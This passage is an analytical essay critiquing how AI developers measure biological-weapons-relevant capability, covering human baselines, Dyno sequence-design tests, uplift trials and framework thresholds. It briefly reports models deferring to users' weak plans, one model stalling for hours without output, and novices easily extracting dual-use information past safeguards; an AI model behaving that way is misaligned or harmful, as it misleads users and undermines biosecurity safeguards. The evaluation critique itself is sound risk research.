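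The model scores are averages over ten runs, corrected for refusals. SecureBio, where most of the researchers work, makes this correction differently from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's Astra card, SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the calculation instead of counting them as correct. This avoids giving a model credit for work it did not do, but the score may then be based on very few attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 refused more than half of the attempts at Fragment Design, so its perfect score covers only the rest. Liu and colleagues mark such results as low-confidence.

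ABC-Bench's main finding is that all the models outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. This cannot be true of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on Screening Evasion, because they refused every attempt at it. The expert scores given with the finding are also means, which can differ greatly from medians in a small group. If seven of the nine people who took the robot task had scored 0 and the other two 0.9, the mean would be 0.20 but the median would be 0, and any model that scored above 0 would have beaten the median expert.

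Still, the perfect scores are far above either kind of average, and models improved quickly on the robot task. OpenAI's 2025 GPT-5 card reports SecureBio's results on what appears to be the same task. A version of GPT-5 trained not to refuse scored 0.15, while a similar version of o3 and the human baseline each scored 0.22. Within a year, the best models went from roughly matching the experts to making no mistakes that the scoring software could detect.

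### Five hours and two skills

The time limit probably lowered the experts' scores. At five hours each, the 34 scored submissions would account for at most 170 hours, so the total of 175 must include some of the time spent on two incomplete submissions that Liu and colleagues excluded. The average across all 36 is 4.9 hours. Either almost everyone worked until the limit, or the researchers calculated the total from the time they had allotted. If the experts did run out of time, the scores show how much an expert can finish in five hours, and an expert who needed seven may score no higher than one who would never have succeeded.

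Pay may have had a similar effect. Someone who used the full five hours earned $40 an hour, and Liu and colleagues mention no bonus for a correct solution. A participant with a plausible but untested program had little financial reason to spend another hour checking it.

The tasks also require both biological reasoning and programming, which people often learn separately. Experts lost points for mistakes in the biology, such as ruling out suitable DNA regions too early, and for mistakes in the code. Liu and colleagues corrected simple errors such as wrong indentation before scoring, which helped the experts, but they did not correct faulty program logic. Each expert had to get both parts right, whereas a biologist in a research group could ask a colleague to look at the code.

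Testing people individually on tasks that require both biology and coding can lower their scores considerably. Someone with a 60 percent chance of getting the biology right and a 50 percent chance of getting the code right will produce a fully correct solution only about 30 percent of the time, if the two are independent. Under the same assumption, a biologist and a programmer who each have a 90 percent chance of getting their own part right will succeed together 81 percent of the time. A model that is good at both has an advantage over individuals that it would not necessarily have over a pair of specialists.

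The entry requirements do not select for specialists in the particular task either. A person can meet them without ever having programmed the robot used in the task, whose instructions are publicly documented and easy for a model to use. Liu and colleagues attribute the models' strong results on two of the tasks to well-documented methods, and they think the models are weaker on Screening Evasion because it has no published solution. The agents outperformed biologists who could program and who worked alone for at most five hours.

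Working conditions also affect models. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write programs for a real robot. When a program failed to compile, a person gave the model the error message and asked it to correct the program. All three laboratory runs succeeded, a better rate than the model achieved in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that in simulation the model had not always checked its work properly, although it had the software to do so. If having to fix errors can improve a model's results this much, it could improve an expert's results too.

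### The cost of an expert team without a time limit

Neither OpenAI nor Liu and colleagues have measured an expert team with unlimited time. OpenAI's consensus combines experts' answers without letting them persuade one another, and its entries do not state how much time they had. ABC-Bench tested experts individually and with a time limit. There is no obvious way to calculate a consensus from its results, because two good programs may share almost no lines of code.

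Testers could estimate part of the effect of working in a team from the ABC-Bench data they already have. Members of a group can write programs separately, run them all in the simulator, and submit one that works. If one expert in five produced a fully working program, a random group of five would have at least one such program about 67 percent of the time. That is more than three times the individual success rate, but still below the perfect scores of the best models.

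A real team baseline would cost much more than the existing ones. Liu and colleagues paid experts $200 for each of 34 submissions, or about $7,000 in total. At the same rate of $40 an hour, five specialists working on one task for a 40-hour week would cost $8,000. One team would not be enough, since it might be unusually good or bad. Ten teams on all three tasks would cost $240,000 in wages, or $1.2 million at $200 an hour. These figures leave out recruitment and supervision, and finding 50 suitable specialists may be harder than raising the money.

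"Unlimited" also needs a practical definition. A team could always read one more paper, and for a troubleshooting question it could repeat the failed experiment in the laboratory, as researchers normally do. The testers would have to decide whether to allow this and when to stop, perhaps when the team says it is finished. As a smaller first step, they could let a few of the ABC-Bench experts continue past five hours and record their scores every hour. If the scores level off, the time limit has little effect on the comparison. If they keep rising, the published baseline is too low for judging whether a model can replace an expert with a normal working schedule.

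### TroubleshootingBench and the STREAM standard

The STREAM standard, which McCaslin and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts, has three requirements for reports that use a human baseline, covering the sample, the scores and the conditions in which people took the test (elicitation). The standard assesses only the reporting, so a poor baseline can meet it if the developer describes it fully.

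The TroubleshootingBench entry in OpenAI's Astra card meets these requirements only in part.

| STREAM requirement | Information in the entry | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sample and recruitment | 12 independent experts with PhDs | Their fields and how OpenAI found them |
| Statistics and differences from the model's test | 80th percentile of 36.4% | Mean, median, range and margin of error; any differences in tools or grading |
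| Elicitation | None | Time limit, web access, pay and time actually spent |

The four fields OpenAI names (virology, genetics, microbiology and protein engineering) are those of the people who wrote the questions. The 12 experts who took the test may have had similar backgrounds, but if each of them answered all 156 questions, many of the questions would have been outside their specialty. SecureBio gave virologists questions in their own areas, so a score of 36.4 percent would mean something different in each case.

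The entry describes the test itself more fully. OpenAI gives the number of questions, their format, how experts wrote and reviewed them, and the score that it treats as a warning sign, all of which STREAM recommends reporting. Liu and colleagues, two of whom helped to write STREAM, provide much more about their participants, including the time limit, pay, required experience and checks for AI use. These details allow readers to criticize the five-hour limit in ABC-Bench. Readers can't assess the time allowed in TroubleshootingBench because OpenAI doesn't report how long the experts had for each question.

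McCaslin and colleagues ask developers that have no human baseline to explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical and to offer another comparison. That request applies to three new tests of biological design in the Astra card, for which OpenAI gives no human scores. OpenAI drew on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts to set the thresholds for these tests. The experts helped decide what score would be worrying but did not provide scores of their own, so passing a threshold would not in itself mean that a model had outperformed an expert.

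## Sequence tests with Dyno Therapeutics: leading specialists

Human scores do exist for one test of biological design. Dyno Therapeutics, which uses AI to engineer gene therapies, has let Anthropic and OpenAI test their models on a task that 57 people have also done. Anthropic places these specialists in machine learning (ML) and biology at "the leading edge of the US ML-bio labor market". They appear to be more highly selected than the virologists and PhD scientists behind the other baselines, which makes this a rare attempt to compare models with highly skilled specialists.

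### The task and the participants

The participant, human or model, receives a small set of RNA sequences, each with a value measured in a laboratory experiment. Dyno reveals little about where the sequences come from or what the experiment measured. The participant has to predict the values for a second set of sequences and propose new sequences with values as high as possible. Most of the work is data analysis, because the participant has to find patterns in a few measurements and decide how far to trust them.

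The prediction score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the sequences in exactly the right order and close to 0 if the order is no better than chance. The design score is the value of the best sequence proposed, however poor the others are. Anthropic calls the design scoring automated but does not explain how Dyno determines the true value of a sequence that is not in its data. If a program estimates that value, a sequence with a high score might still perform poorly in a laboratory.

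Both companies stress that the data is unpublished. A model may have been trained on a published dataset, so a high score could come from memorization. Hiding the origin of the sequences is a second safeguard, since it prevents a model from using training data about a familiar molecule.

Dyno told the human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on the task. Anthropic gave its models two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, standard scientific software and a limit on how much text they could process. The time limits are similar, but a model that writes a long program in a minute can do more in two hours than a person can. Anthropic does not report what hardware the people had or whether the more recent participants could use AI.

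Dyno has collected the human scores since 2018. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls the participants "human candidates", which suggests that Dyno used the task to assess job applicants, although it does not confirm this. Applicants would have had a strong reason to do well, probably stronger than the $200 per task that the biologists in ABC-Bench earned.

### Results for Claude models

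Anthropic gives each model eight attempts and averages the scores. A model passes the lower of two marks if its average is above the 75th percentile of the human participants, and the higher mark if its average is above the best participant's score. The table shows the results Anthropic reported for four models in 2026.

| Model | Reported | Mean design score | Mean prediction score | Best single attempts |
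|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Above 75th percentile | Above 90th percentile | Nearer to the top human on prediction than earlier models |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | Above 75th percentile | Above 90th percentile | One beat the best human design |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Above 75th percentile | Above 75th percentile | One beat the top human at predicting the best sequences |
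| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | Above 75th percentile | Above 90th percentile | One beat the top human on prediction |

Anthropic does not report that any of these models had a mean score above the higher mark. In a group of 57, up to 14 people could have done better than a model whose mean was above the 75th percentile, and up to five could have done better than one whose mean was above the 90th.

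Anthropic describes the Mythos Preview result in three ways. In a chart caption, it places the model's mean in the top quartile of performers in the US labor market. In the overview of results, it calls Mythos Preview the first model to "nearly match leading experts". In the test's conclusion, it states that the model can "match the top performers". The caption is the most accurate. "Nearly match" is defensible because some attempts came close to the best human prediction, but "match the top performers" is true of the average attempt only if "top performers" means the whole top quartile. Anthropic repeats this last wording, with small changes, for the three later models.

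The human comparison barely changed between April and September, partly because the two marks are so far apart. To tell its recent models apart, Anthropic added two measures: the accuracy of predictions for the top 5 percent of sequences, and the median value of all the designs a model proposed. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 better at design than both Mythos 5 and Opus 5 by the median measure.

Anthropic did not set new thresholds for these measures, and it kept the original scores for the comparison with people because participants had tried to maximize those. This is sensible, since someone who knows that only the best design counts can fill the rest of the list with risky ideas, and a comparison of medians would penalize them for it.

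### The mean of eight attempts and the best of ten

OpenAI reported a result on a Dyno task in the same month that Anthropic reported its result for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), which announced a model specialized for biology and drug discovery, reports that the best of ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts on prediction and around the 84th on generating sequences. OpenAI compared the model with "57 historical scores", so the human group is almost certainly the same one Anthropic used. In a group of that size, ranking above the 95th percentile means that at most two people did better, and ranking around the 84th means that about nine did.

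OpenAI's 95th percentile sounds better than Anthropic's 90th, but it is the best of ten results, while Anthropic's is a mean.

The best of ten attempts can rank far above the average attempt. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the participants, so that each attempt is equally likely to land anywhere in their ranking. Its average attempt will be at the 50th percentile, but its best of ten will on average be at the 91st (10 divided by 11). That best attempt will reach the 84th percentile or higher more than four times in five, and it will exceed the 95th about 40 percent of the time. A typical participant with ten independent tries could therefore produce figures like those OpenAI published for GPT-Rosalind.

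This example probably exaggerates the effect, since ten attempts by one model are likely to be more alike than the work of ten different people. If GPT-Rosalind's attempts on prediction all fell between the 85th and 96th percentiles, its mean would be around the 90th, and the model would be excellent whether judged by its best attempt or its mean. OpenAI does not publish the mean or the other nine results, so the model could be consistently strong or mediocre with one lucky attempt.

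The human scores probably come from one attempt per person. Anthropic reports 57 participants, who had no access to earlier attempts, and OpenAI reports 57 scores. Neither company explicitly states how many times each person could submit. If each person submitted once, OpenAI compared the best of ten model attempts with each person's only attempt, and the people would also have ranked higher with nine more attempts.

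Anthropic's reports of single attempts that beat the best human have a milder form of the same problem. If a model were no better than the participants, at least one of its eight attempts would beat all 57 people about 12 percent of the time (8 divided by 65) on any one measure. The Claude models are clearly better than the typical participant, so an occasional win over the best one is expected and adds little to what the mean already shows.

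For its higher mark, Anthropic compares a model's mean score with the best human score. This favors the humans, because the top score in a group of 57 partly reflects luck. A model as skilled as the top scorer could still fall short of the mark.

GPT-Rosalind's higher percentile was for prediction, where a best-of-ten score is less realistic than it is for design. A company can make and measure ten proposed sequences and keep the best, but it has to choose between ten sets of predictions before knowing which is right, and testing each approach on part of the training data will not always identify the best one.

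Anthropic also runs a version of the test in which the model receives eight reports from past attempts by Mythos Preview, with their scores, and has up to 24 hours of tool use to improve on them. Mythos 5 improved on every measure except the prediction score for all sequences, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Anthropic leaves the human scores out of these charts because the participants had no such help.

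### A recruited group and the world's best

The best of the 57 participants is probably not the best specialist in the world. Suppose, to use an invented number, that 500 people worldwide worked at this level. If Dyno had tested 57 of them at random, the chance of including the single best would be only about 11 percent. The participants were not a random sample, however. If they were job applicants, the group probably contained few people who run their own laboratories or hold senior posts elsewhere. Anthropic also describes only the US market.

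The long collection period may also lower the human scores. Software for this kind of analysis has improved a great deal since 2018, so early participants had weaker tools than a model tested in 2026. Anthropic does not break the scores down by year. If recent participants did much better than early ones, a model would rank lower among people with current tools than it does in the published results.

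A specialist who has worked on one family of molecules for 20 years knows which changes tend to break them and which published results are unreliable. That knowledge is of little use when the data's origin is hidden and the specialist does not know which molecule the numbers describe. Hiding the origin makes the test a fairer measure of reasoning, but it also removes much of the advantage a world-leading specialist has over a good data scientist who knows some biology.

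The results support the narrower but still strong claim that, on a short data-analysis task with unfamiliar sequences, several Claude models do better on average than at least three quarters of a group of capable people in the field. None of the tests of troubleshooting knowledge shows this, because the people who took them answered questions instead of building something from data.

### Sequence design and scientific judgment

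Anthropic uses the test as evidence about CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It argues that many different biological threats depend on the ability to design sequences, so a model that improves at design raises several risks at once. A general design test can reveal this improvement early, without using harmful material. Anthropic calls the test a "necessary but insufficient" indicator, so a high score alone would not show that a model has reached the threshold, though a low score would be reassuring. OpenAI presents its result as a benefit and considers the test a meaningful signal of how a model performs in scientists' daily work.

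In Anthropic's phrase, "insufficient" is easy to accept, but "necessary" is more doubtful, because many leading virologists could not write the software for this task in three hours, and a model that scored badly could still help a team that already has good design programs. A low score would therefore be less reassuring than the phrase implies.

Other sequence tests give different results. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers the successor to GPT-Rosalind, contains no Dyno result but describes two other tests. In the first, the model had to pick out the single working protein from five similar candidates, without knowing how many of them worked. It solved 3.13 percent of the problems, even with four attempts at each. OpenAI's threshold for concern was 50 percent. In the second, the model's DNA designs beat those of a free program 13.64 percent of the time, against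 a threshold of 80 percent. Neither test has a human baseline, so specialists might also have done badly. Still, a high rank on Dyno's task does not carry over to every task with biological sequences.

In Anthropic's second Dyno test, a model estimates whether modified shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will form properly. The overview table in the Mythos 5 system card lists "expert baselines" among the comparisons for this test, but the caption to the results states that no human baseline is available. Anthropic instead compares the models with a simple use of an existing program. It nevertheless counts the result among its strongest evidence that Mythos 5 came near the CB-2 threshold. Several earlier models did worse with potentially misleading training data than without it, while Mythos 5 did about as well either way. Anthropic takes this as a sign of better scientific judgment,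 but it is a modest sign, since knowing when to distrust a dataset is only a small part of running a research project.

A short test can miss weaknesses that a longer assignment reveals. On the original Dyno task, Opus 5 did slightly better overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic then had both models plan and run a protein-design project with 24 hours, a budget of $10,000 and a target of 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. Opus 5 ran the project twice. In one run it gave up on part of the goal and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other it delivered nothing and produced no output for the last eight hours. Anthropic attributes this to the model endlessly checking its own work. Three runs are too few for a firm ranking, and Anthropic used an early version of Opus 5, but the failures concerned planning and priorities, which a two-hour task hardly tests.

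Specialists who work with the models notice similar weaknesses. Anthropic asks outside experts to rate its models' help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 stands for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. More than a dozen experts tested Mythos Preview, and their median rating was 2, for help that saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic says that by September no expert had given any of its models a 4. The experts found that Mythos 5.1 rarely had new ideas and tended to build on a user's weak plan instead of challenging it. These ratings are subjective, but they cover choices that Dyno makes for its test takers, such as which problem to work on and what data to collect.

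In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic explains that it gives impressive test scores less weight because AI systems tend to do less well in real work than on clearly specified tasks.

It is less cautious about what the scores mean for people who use the model. Anthropic concludes from the Mythos Preview result that the model can "notably uplift teams" that design sequences from a small amount of data, but the model worked alone in the test. A group without a machine learning specialist might gain a great deal from such a model, while a group that already employs one of Dyno's best participants might gain little except speed.

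## Trials in which people use the model

Uplift trials compare people who use a model with similar people who don't. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks them as the strongest evidence that AI adds to biological risk, ahead of tests in which a model works alone. Most published trials are small, and few include leading specialists.

### How an uplift trial works

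Researchers recruit people with similar training and divide them at random into two groups. Everyone gets the same task, the same time limit and, in most biology trials, internet access. One group also gets the model. Researchers estimate uplift as the difference between the groups' average results.

Random assignment keeps the groups comparable. If participants could choose, people who were already good with AI tools might pick the model more often, and their skill would look like uplift. In a small trial, chance can still put the stronger participants in one group. Careful researchers also blind the graders to who had the model, because a grader who expects it to help may mark its users' work more generously. Some researchers register their analysis plan in advance so that they can't pick whichever measure happens to show a difference.

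Researchers can report uplift as a difference or as a ratio, and the choice can change which group seems to gain more. If a model raises novices' scores from 5 to 20 percent and experts' scores from 40 to 60 percent, the experts gain more points (20 against 15), but the novices' scores quadruple while the experts' grow by half. On a scale that ends at 100, a group that starts at 40 can multiply its score by at most 2.5.

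A trial also measures uplift only for the kind of people who took part. To compare the gains of novices and experts, researchers would need four groups: novices with and without the model, and experts with and without it.

### Anthropic's planning trial in 2025

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the groups had 8 to 10 people, whom Anthropic hired through two contractors, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored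 much higher than the control group and that their plans had substantially fewer critical failures.

Anthropic set its level for "significant additional risk" at five times the control group's score, which was about 25 percent. Ho and Berg, writing for the research organization Epoch AI, pointed out that five times 25 percent is 125 percent. No participant could reach that level if the scale stops at 100.

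Anthropic also stated the level as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without a formula that Ho and Berg could find. They suggest this one:

raw uplift = (score with the model − control score) / score with the model

A fivefold gain gives exactly 0.8 on this formula, whatever the control score. But with a control score of 25 percent, even a perfect plan would reach only 0.75. Ho and Berg would have found a simple difference between the two scores more natural, but with the same control score, a difference of 0.8 would require a score of 105 percent.

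The scale may have gone above 100, but Ho and Berg could not tell because Anthropic had published neither the rubric nor the range of possible scores. They accept that a detailed rubric might help an attacker, but they see little danger in publishing the range. Anthropic does not appear to have replied. Its own account of the trial, from three months later, does not mention the fivefold level.

A trial cannot warn of danger if nobody can reach its warning level. Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Opus 4 without waiting for that level to be reached, as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training. Ho and Berg think this was largely justified. They also note that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published clear thresholds for their individual tests, so Anthropic was open to this criticism partly because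 it had disclosed more.

### PhD biologists with and without Claude

In April 2026, Anthropic evaluated Claude Mythos Preview using a measure that avoids the problem with ratios. Biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or biodefense had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure already in the scientific literature. Graders counted critical failures, meaning mistakes that would each make the whole procedure fail. A protocol could have up to 18, and Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

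| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than six other biologists who had only the internet. The comparison between models is less certain. Biologists with Opus 4.6 made one more critical failure on average than those with Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.6 is the stronger model in most other respects. Anthropic points out that the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had only three. With ten people in a group, the difference may also be noise. The Mythos Preview group averaged 2.3 fewer critical failures than the Opus 4.6 group.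 This gap is larger, and both groups had three days, so it is better evidence of improvement. Anthropic does not mention random assignment or blinded graders in its entry on the trial.

None of the protocols would have worked. The best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, as did the best one written with Opus 4.6, and one is enough to ruin the procedure. Measured by the number of usable protocols, the uplift was therefore zero. The average number of critical failures is still informative, because someone with four mistakes to correct is closer to a working protocol than someone with seven. How much closer depends on whether they can recognize the mistakes, which the trial did not test.

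The biologists also added little to what the model could do alone. Without them, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical failures, although it had more tools in those runs. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly found that people working with AI do worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

Anthropic counted people with a PhD and no weapons background as experts in one report and as non-experts in the next. Its overview of its tests describes the biologists' trial as measuring uplift to "human experts". Two months later, the report on Claude Mythos 5 described a trial in which seven PhD chemists had the model and three had only the internet, and it called the three a "non-expert control group". This is presumably because the chemists had no special knowledge of weapons, but the biologists had none either.

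If a relevant PhD is enough to make someone an expert, both trials had a control group of experts working without a model, and these trials are the closest Anthropic has come in its published work to measuring how experts perform with a model's help. But both control groups were very small. In a group of three chemists, replacing one average participant with one who scores 30 points higher would raise the group's average by ten points. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" from the chemistry trial but no scores.

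Anthropic mentions no control group for its other trials of this kind. For Mythos Preview, ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours each to write a scenario for a biological catastrophe, and outside experts judged whether the model had helped substantially and whether the plan could succeed. The experts found that no plan met both conditions. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used five teams, each made up of a PhD biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of LLMs. Every team's plan had critical gaps. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but this is their opinion about what would have happened without the model, since nobody did the task unaided.

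### Generalists and specialists with the same model

In an exercise described in the Mythos 5 report, six PhD-level biologists each teamed up with an LLM expert for 16 hours to develop a strategy for protecting crops from an imagined disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant diseases, including two world-leading experts on the subject of the task, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic takes this to suggest that access to the model "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

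Everyone in the exercise had the model, so the exercise doesn't measure uplift. To show that Mythos 5 closed a gap between generalists and specialists, the organizers would have to know how large the gap was without it. Specialists might have won easily without the model, which would make the result remarkable. Or the gap may have been small anyway, because a 16-hour paper exercise might give specialists little chance to use what they know. The sample is also so small that if the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance.

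Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise, repeated it with Mythos 5.1, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes. Five teams took part this time, two of them with specialists. The specialist teams scored marginally higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which submissions came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists still did better on small technical points. For example, they noticed a tradeoff between two parts of the design that the model had not flagged.

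The two rounds make it fairly likely that expert graders would rate a research plan by a generalist with a recent Claude model about as highly as one by a specialist with the same model. Nobody has carried out the plans, so we don't know whether they would work. The exercise also cannot show how a generalist with the model compares with a world-leading expert working without it, which is the comparison that matters for replacing the expert.

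The graders of the first round also estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, or 72.5 on average. The teams took two eight-hour days. If the estimates are right, the work went about 36 times faster, or 18 times if the 72.5 days are for one person and both team members' hours are counted. But the estimates are guesses, since nobody did the work without AI tools. In the second round, seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. This suggests they found it very useful, but there was no group of biologists with 16 hours and no model to test whether they were right.

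### How specialists rate the model's help

Outside specialists rated Mythos Preview after red-teaming exercises in which they played an attacker and worked through a scenario with the model. Their median rating was 2 out of 4. Only two of the biology experts gave it a 3, which means help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist.

The scale mixes the model's expertise with its benefit to the user. Ratings of 1, 3 and 4 compare the model with a junior specialist, a knowledgeable specialist and a world-leading expert, respectively. A rating of 2 describes a benefit to the user, such as saved time or help with neighboring fields. A leading virologist could save weeks by using a model that knows far less virology than they do, so the benefit to the user does not have to increase with the model's expertise.

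Anthropic counts a median rating of 2 or more as a meaningful sign of CB-1 capability, the ability to help people with basic technical training. But the ratings come from specialists, who know what to ask and can discard bad suggestions, so a model that saves them time could still mislead a beginner.

Experts' ratings of the same model can also vary widely. Two of the three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as equivalent to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third rated it 0. The biology experts' median rating was again 2, and those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the newer model the same or lower. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, criticizes Anthropic for relying on a panel that may have had fewer than ten experts and on subjective grading that no third party checked. It still agrees with Anthropic's overall conclusion about the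 model.

None of these exercises included a group of specialists working on the same scenarios without the model. Anthropic assumes experts could produce workable plans on their own, so it pays more attention to their ratings of the model's help than to the quality of their plans. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence about top specialists consists of their own estimates of how much they gained.

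### Novices in the laboratory and at the computer

Trials with novices are larger. Two from February 2026, one in a laboratory and one at a computer, gave very different results.

Earlier laboratory studies had been too small to support firm conclusions. In 2024, Anthropic had eight people carry out basic laboratory procedures, some using Claude and others using only the internet. Anthropic found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, so there was little room for the model to help.

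In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues report a randomized trial of 153 novices who had either mid-2025 models or only the internet. They registered the design in advance and had independent judges assess the results. Of the novices with models, 5.2 percent finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. Participants in both groups rated YouTube above any single model.

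The percentages match 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so the groups differed by one person. With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. A rough calculation from those counts gives a 95 percent range of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio between the groups, which means the models could have cut the chance of finishing by four fifths or nearly tripled it. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent.

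Individual tasks give more information because more people succeed at them. In an analysis added after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with no benefit or some harm. Small gains could still add up over a long procedure. If a novice had to complete three tasks in a row, and the model made success at each 1.4 times as likely, completing all three would be about 2.7 times as likely. The number of people who finished shows no such increase, but it is too small to rule one out.

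The models helped far more with tasks done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored unaided experts on three of the four sets that experts had taken. Of the novices, 89.6 percent reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models despite the safeguards.

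The two ratios, 4.16 for computer-based tasks and 1.4 for laboratory work, measure different things. In a computer-based task, a novice who copies a correct answer from the model has finished. In a laboratory, the novice has to carry out the instruction by hand, notice when something looks wrong, and describe it well enough for the model to help. A large ratio is also easier to reach when the control group does badly. If the unaided novices got only 5 percent of answers right, a 4.16-fold gain would take them to about 21 percent.

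Zhang and colleagues tested novices with and without models, but experts only without them. They found that a novice with a model can outperform an unaided expert on some tests, but they could not determine whether experts with a model would have regained the lead. The conditions may also have favored the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had a short limit for each question.

### How much an expert can gain

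How much experts gain from using a model depends partly on how often the model is right where they are wrong, and on whether they can recognize those cases. The model's lead over experts on a test is therefore not enough to determine the gain.

Suppose that a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly and a typical expert 40 percent, and that their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 24 percent of the questions, only the expert on 16 percent, and only the model on 36 percent. The expert's score with the model is then:

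assisted score = both right + (a × only the expert right) + (b × only the model right)

Here a is the share of correct answers that the expert keeps when the model disagrees, and b is the share of wrong answers that the expert replaces with the model's answer when the model is right. The formula leaves out questions that the expert and the model get right only by working together. The table applies it to this expert and to a top specialist who gets 80 percent right alone. "Good judgment" means that a and b are both 0.9, and "weak judgment" means that they are both 0.6.

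| User | Alone | With the model, good judgment | With the model, weak judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical expert | 40% | 71% | 55% |
| Top specialist | 80% | 88% | 74% |

A model that scores 60 percent raises the typical expert's score by 31 points if the expert judges its answers well, and by 15 points if the expert judges them poorly. The top specialist gains 8 points with good judgment and loses 6 with weak judgment. With weak judgment, the typical expert would score higher by copying the model's answers, and the specialist would score higher by ignoring them.

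The specialist's gain is small here because the specialist misses only 20 percent of the questions and the model gets 60 percent of those right, which limits the gain to 12 points. Real projects have no maximum score, and a specialist can use the time a model saves to try more ideas or move into neighboring fields where they are closer to a beginner. Several of the specialists who tested Mythos Preview independently reported that it helped most where they knew least. One of them cautioned that people may be worse at recognizing a model's errors outside their own field, so some of this help may be an illusion.

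Other evidence suggests that expertise increases the gain. In its chemistry tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model provided more capability to users who had more scientific expertise and were better at drawing answers out of it. Similarly, testers of Mythos 5.1 saw that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. Expertise alone may not be enough, since Anthropic thinks that even expert researchers with substantial LLM experience find it difficult and error-prone to get the most scientific help out of a model.

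These findings are compatible, because a specialist has less to learn from the model but can make better use of its output. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the task. A specialist may gain nothing on a routine question in their own field, but may gain more than a novice would on a project that spans three fields.

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an Effective Altruism Forum post responding to the laboratory trial, argues that uplift to experts comes before uplift to novices and matters more for the most extreme dangers. This is plausible for threats that need research skills, because experts start closer to success. But there are far more novices, so a smaller gain for each could still add substantial risk.

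Leading specialists are scarce, so it is hard to fill two groups with them. Researchers could recruit fewer by using a crossover design, in which each specialist does two comparable, harmless tasks in random order, one with the model and one without it. This compares each specialist's work with their own, so differences in skill between specialists don't obscure the model's effect. Blinded graders could mark both pieces of work, and the researchers could record the hours spent on each. Ten specialists would still give only a rough estimate, but it would be based on measured performance rather than impressions of how useful the model was.

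## OpenAI, Amazon and Google DeepMind: the expert as helper and as user

An uplift trial commits a developer to act only if the result crosses a threshold in the developer's framework, so the wording of the threshold matters as much as the trial. In OpenAI's frameworks, an expert is sometimes the person using the model and sometimes the adviser whose help the model replaces. Amazon uses "expert-level" to describe the teaching a model provides. Google defines its threshold without mentioning experts.

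### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI then requires safeguards against misuse before it releases the model.

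A model reaches Critical if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI commits to halting further development at that point until it has specified strong enough safeguards.

For its High threshold, OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". A model's help counts only if it lets the novice do more than they could with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. ChatGPT came out after that, so a new model can cross the threshold even if it adds nothing to what rival chatbots already offer.

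The definition of a novice requires at least a basic technical background but sets no clear maximum. A biologist with a PhD and no knowledge of weapons meets that requirement, so a trial with such biologists might count as evidence about novices. Anthropic called people with this kind of training experts in one report and non-experts in the next.

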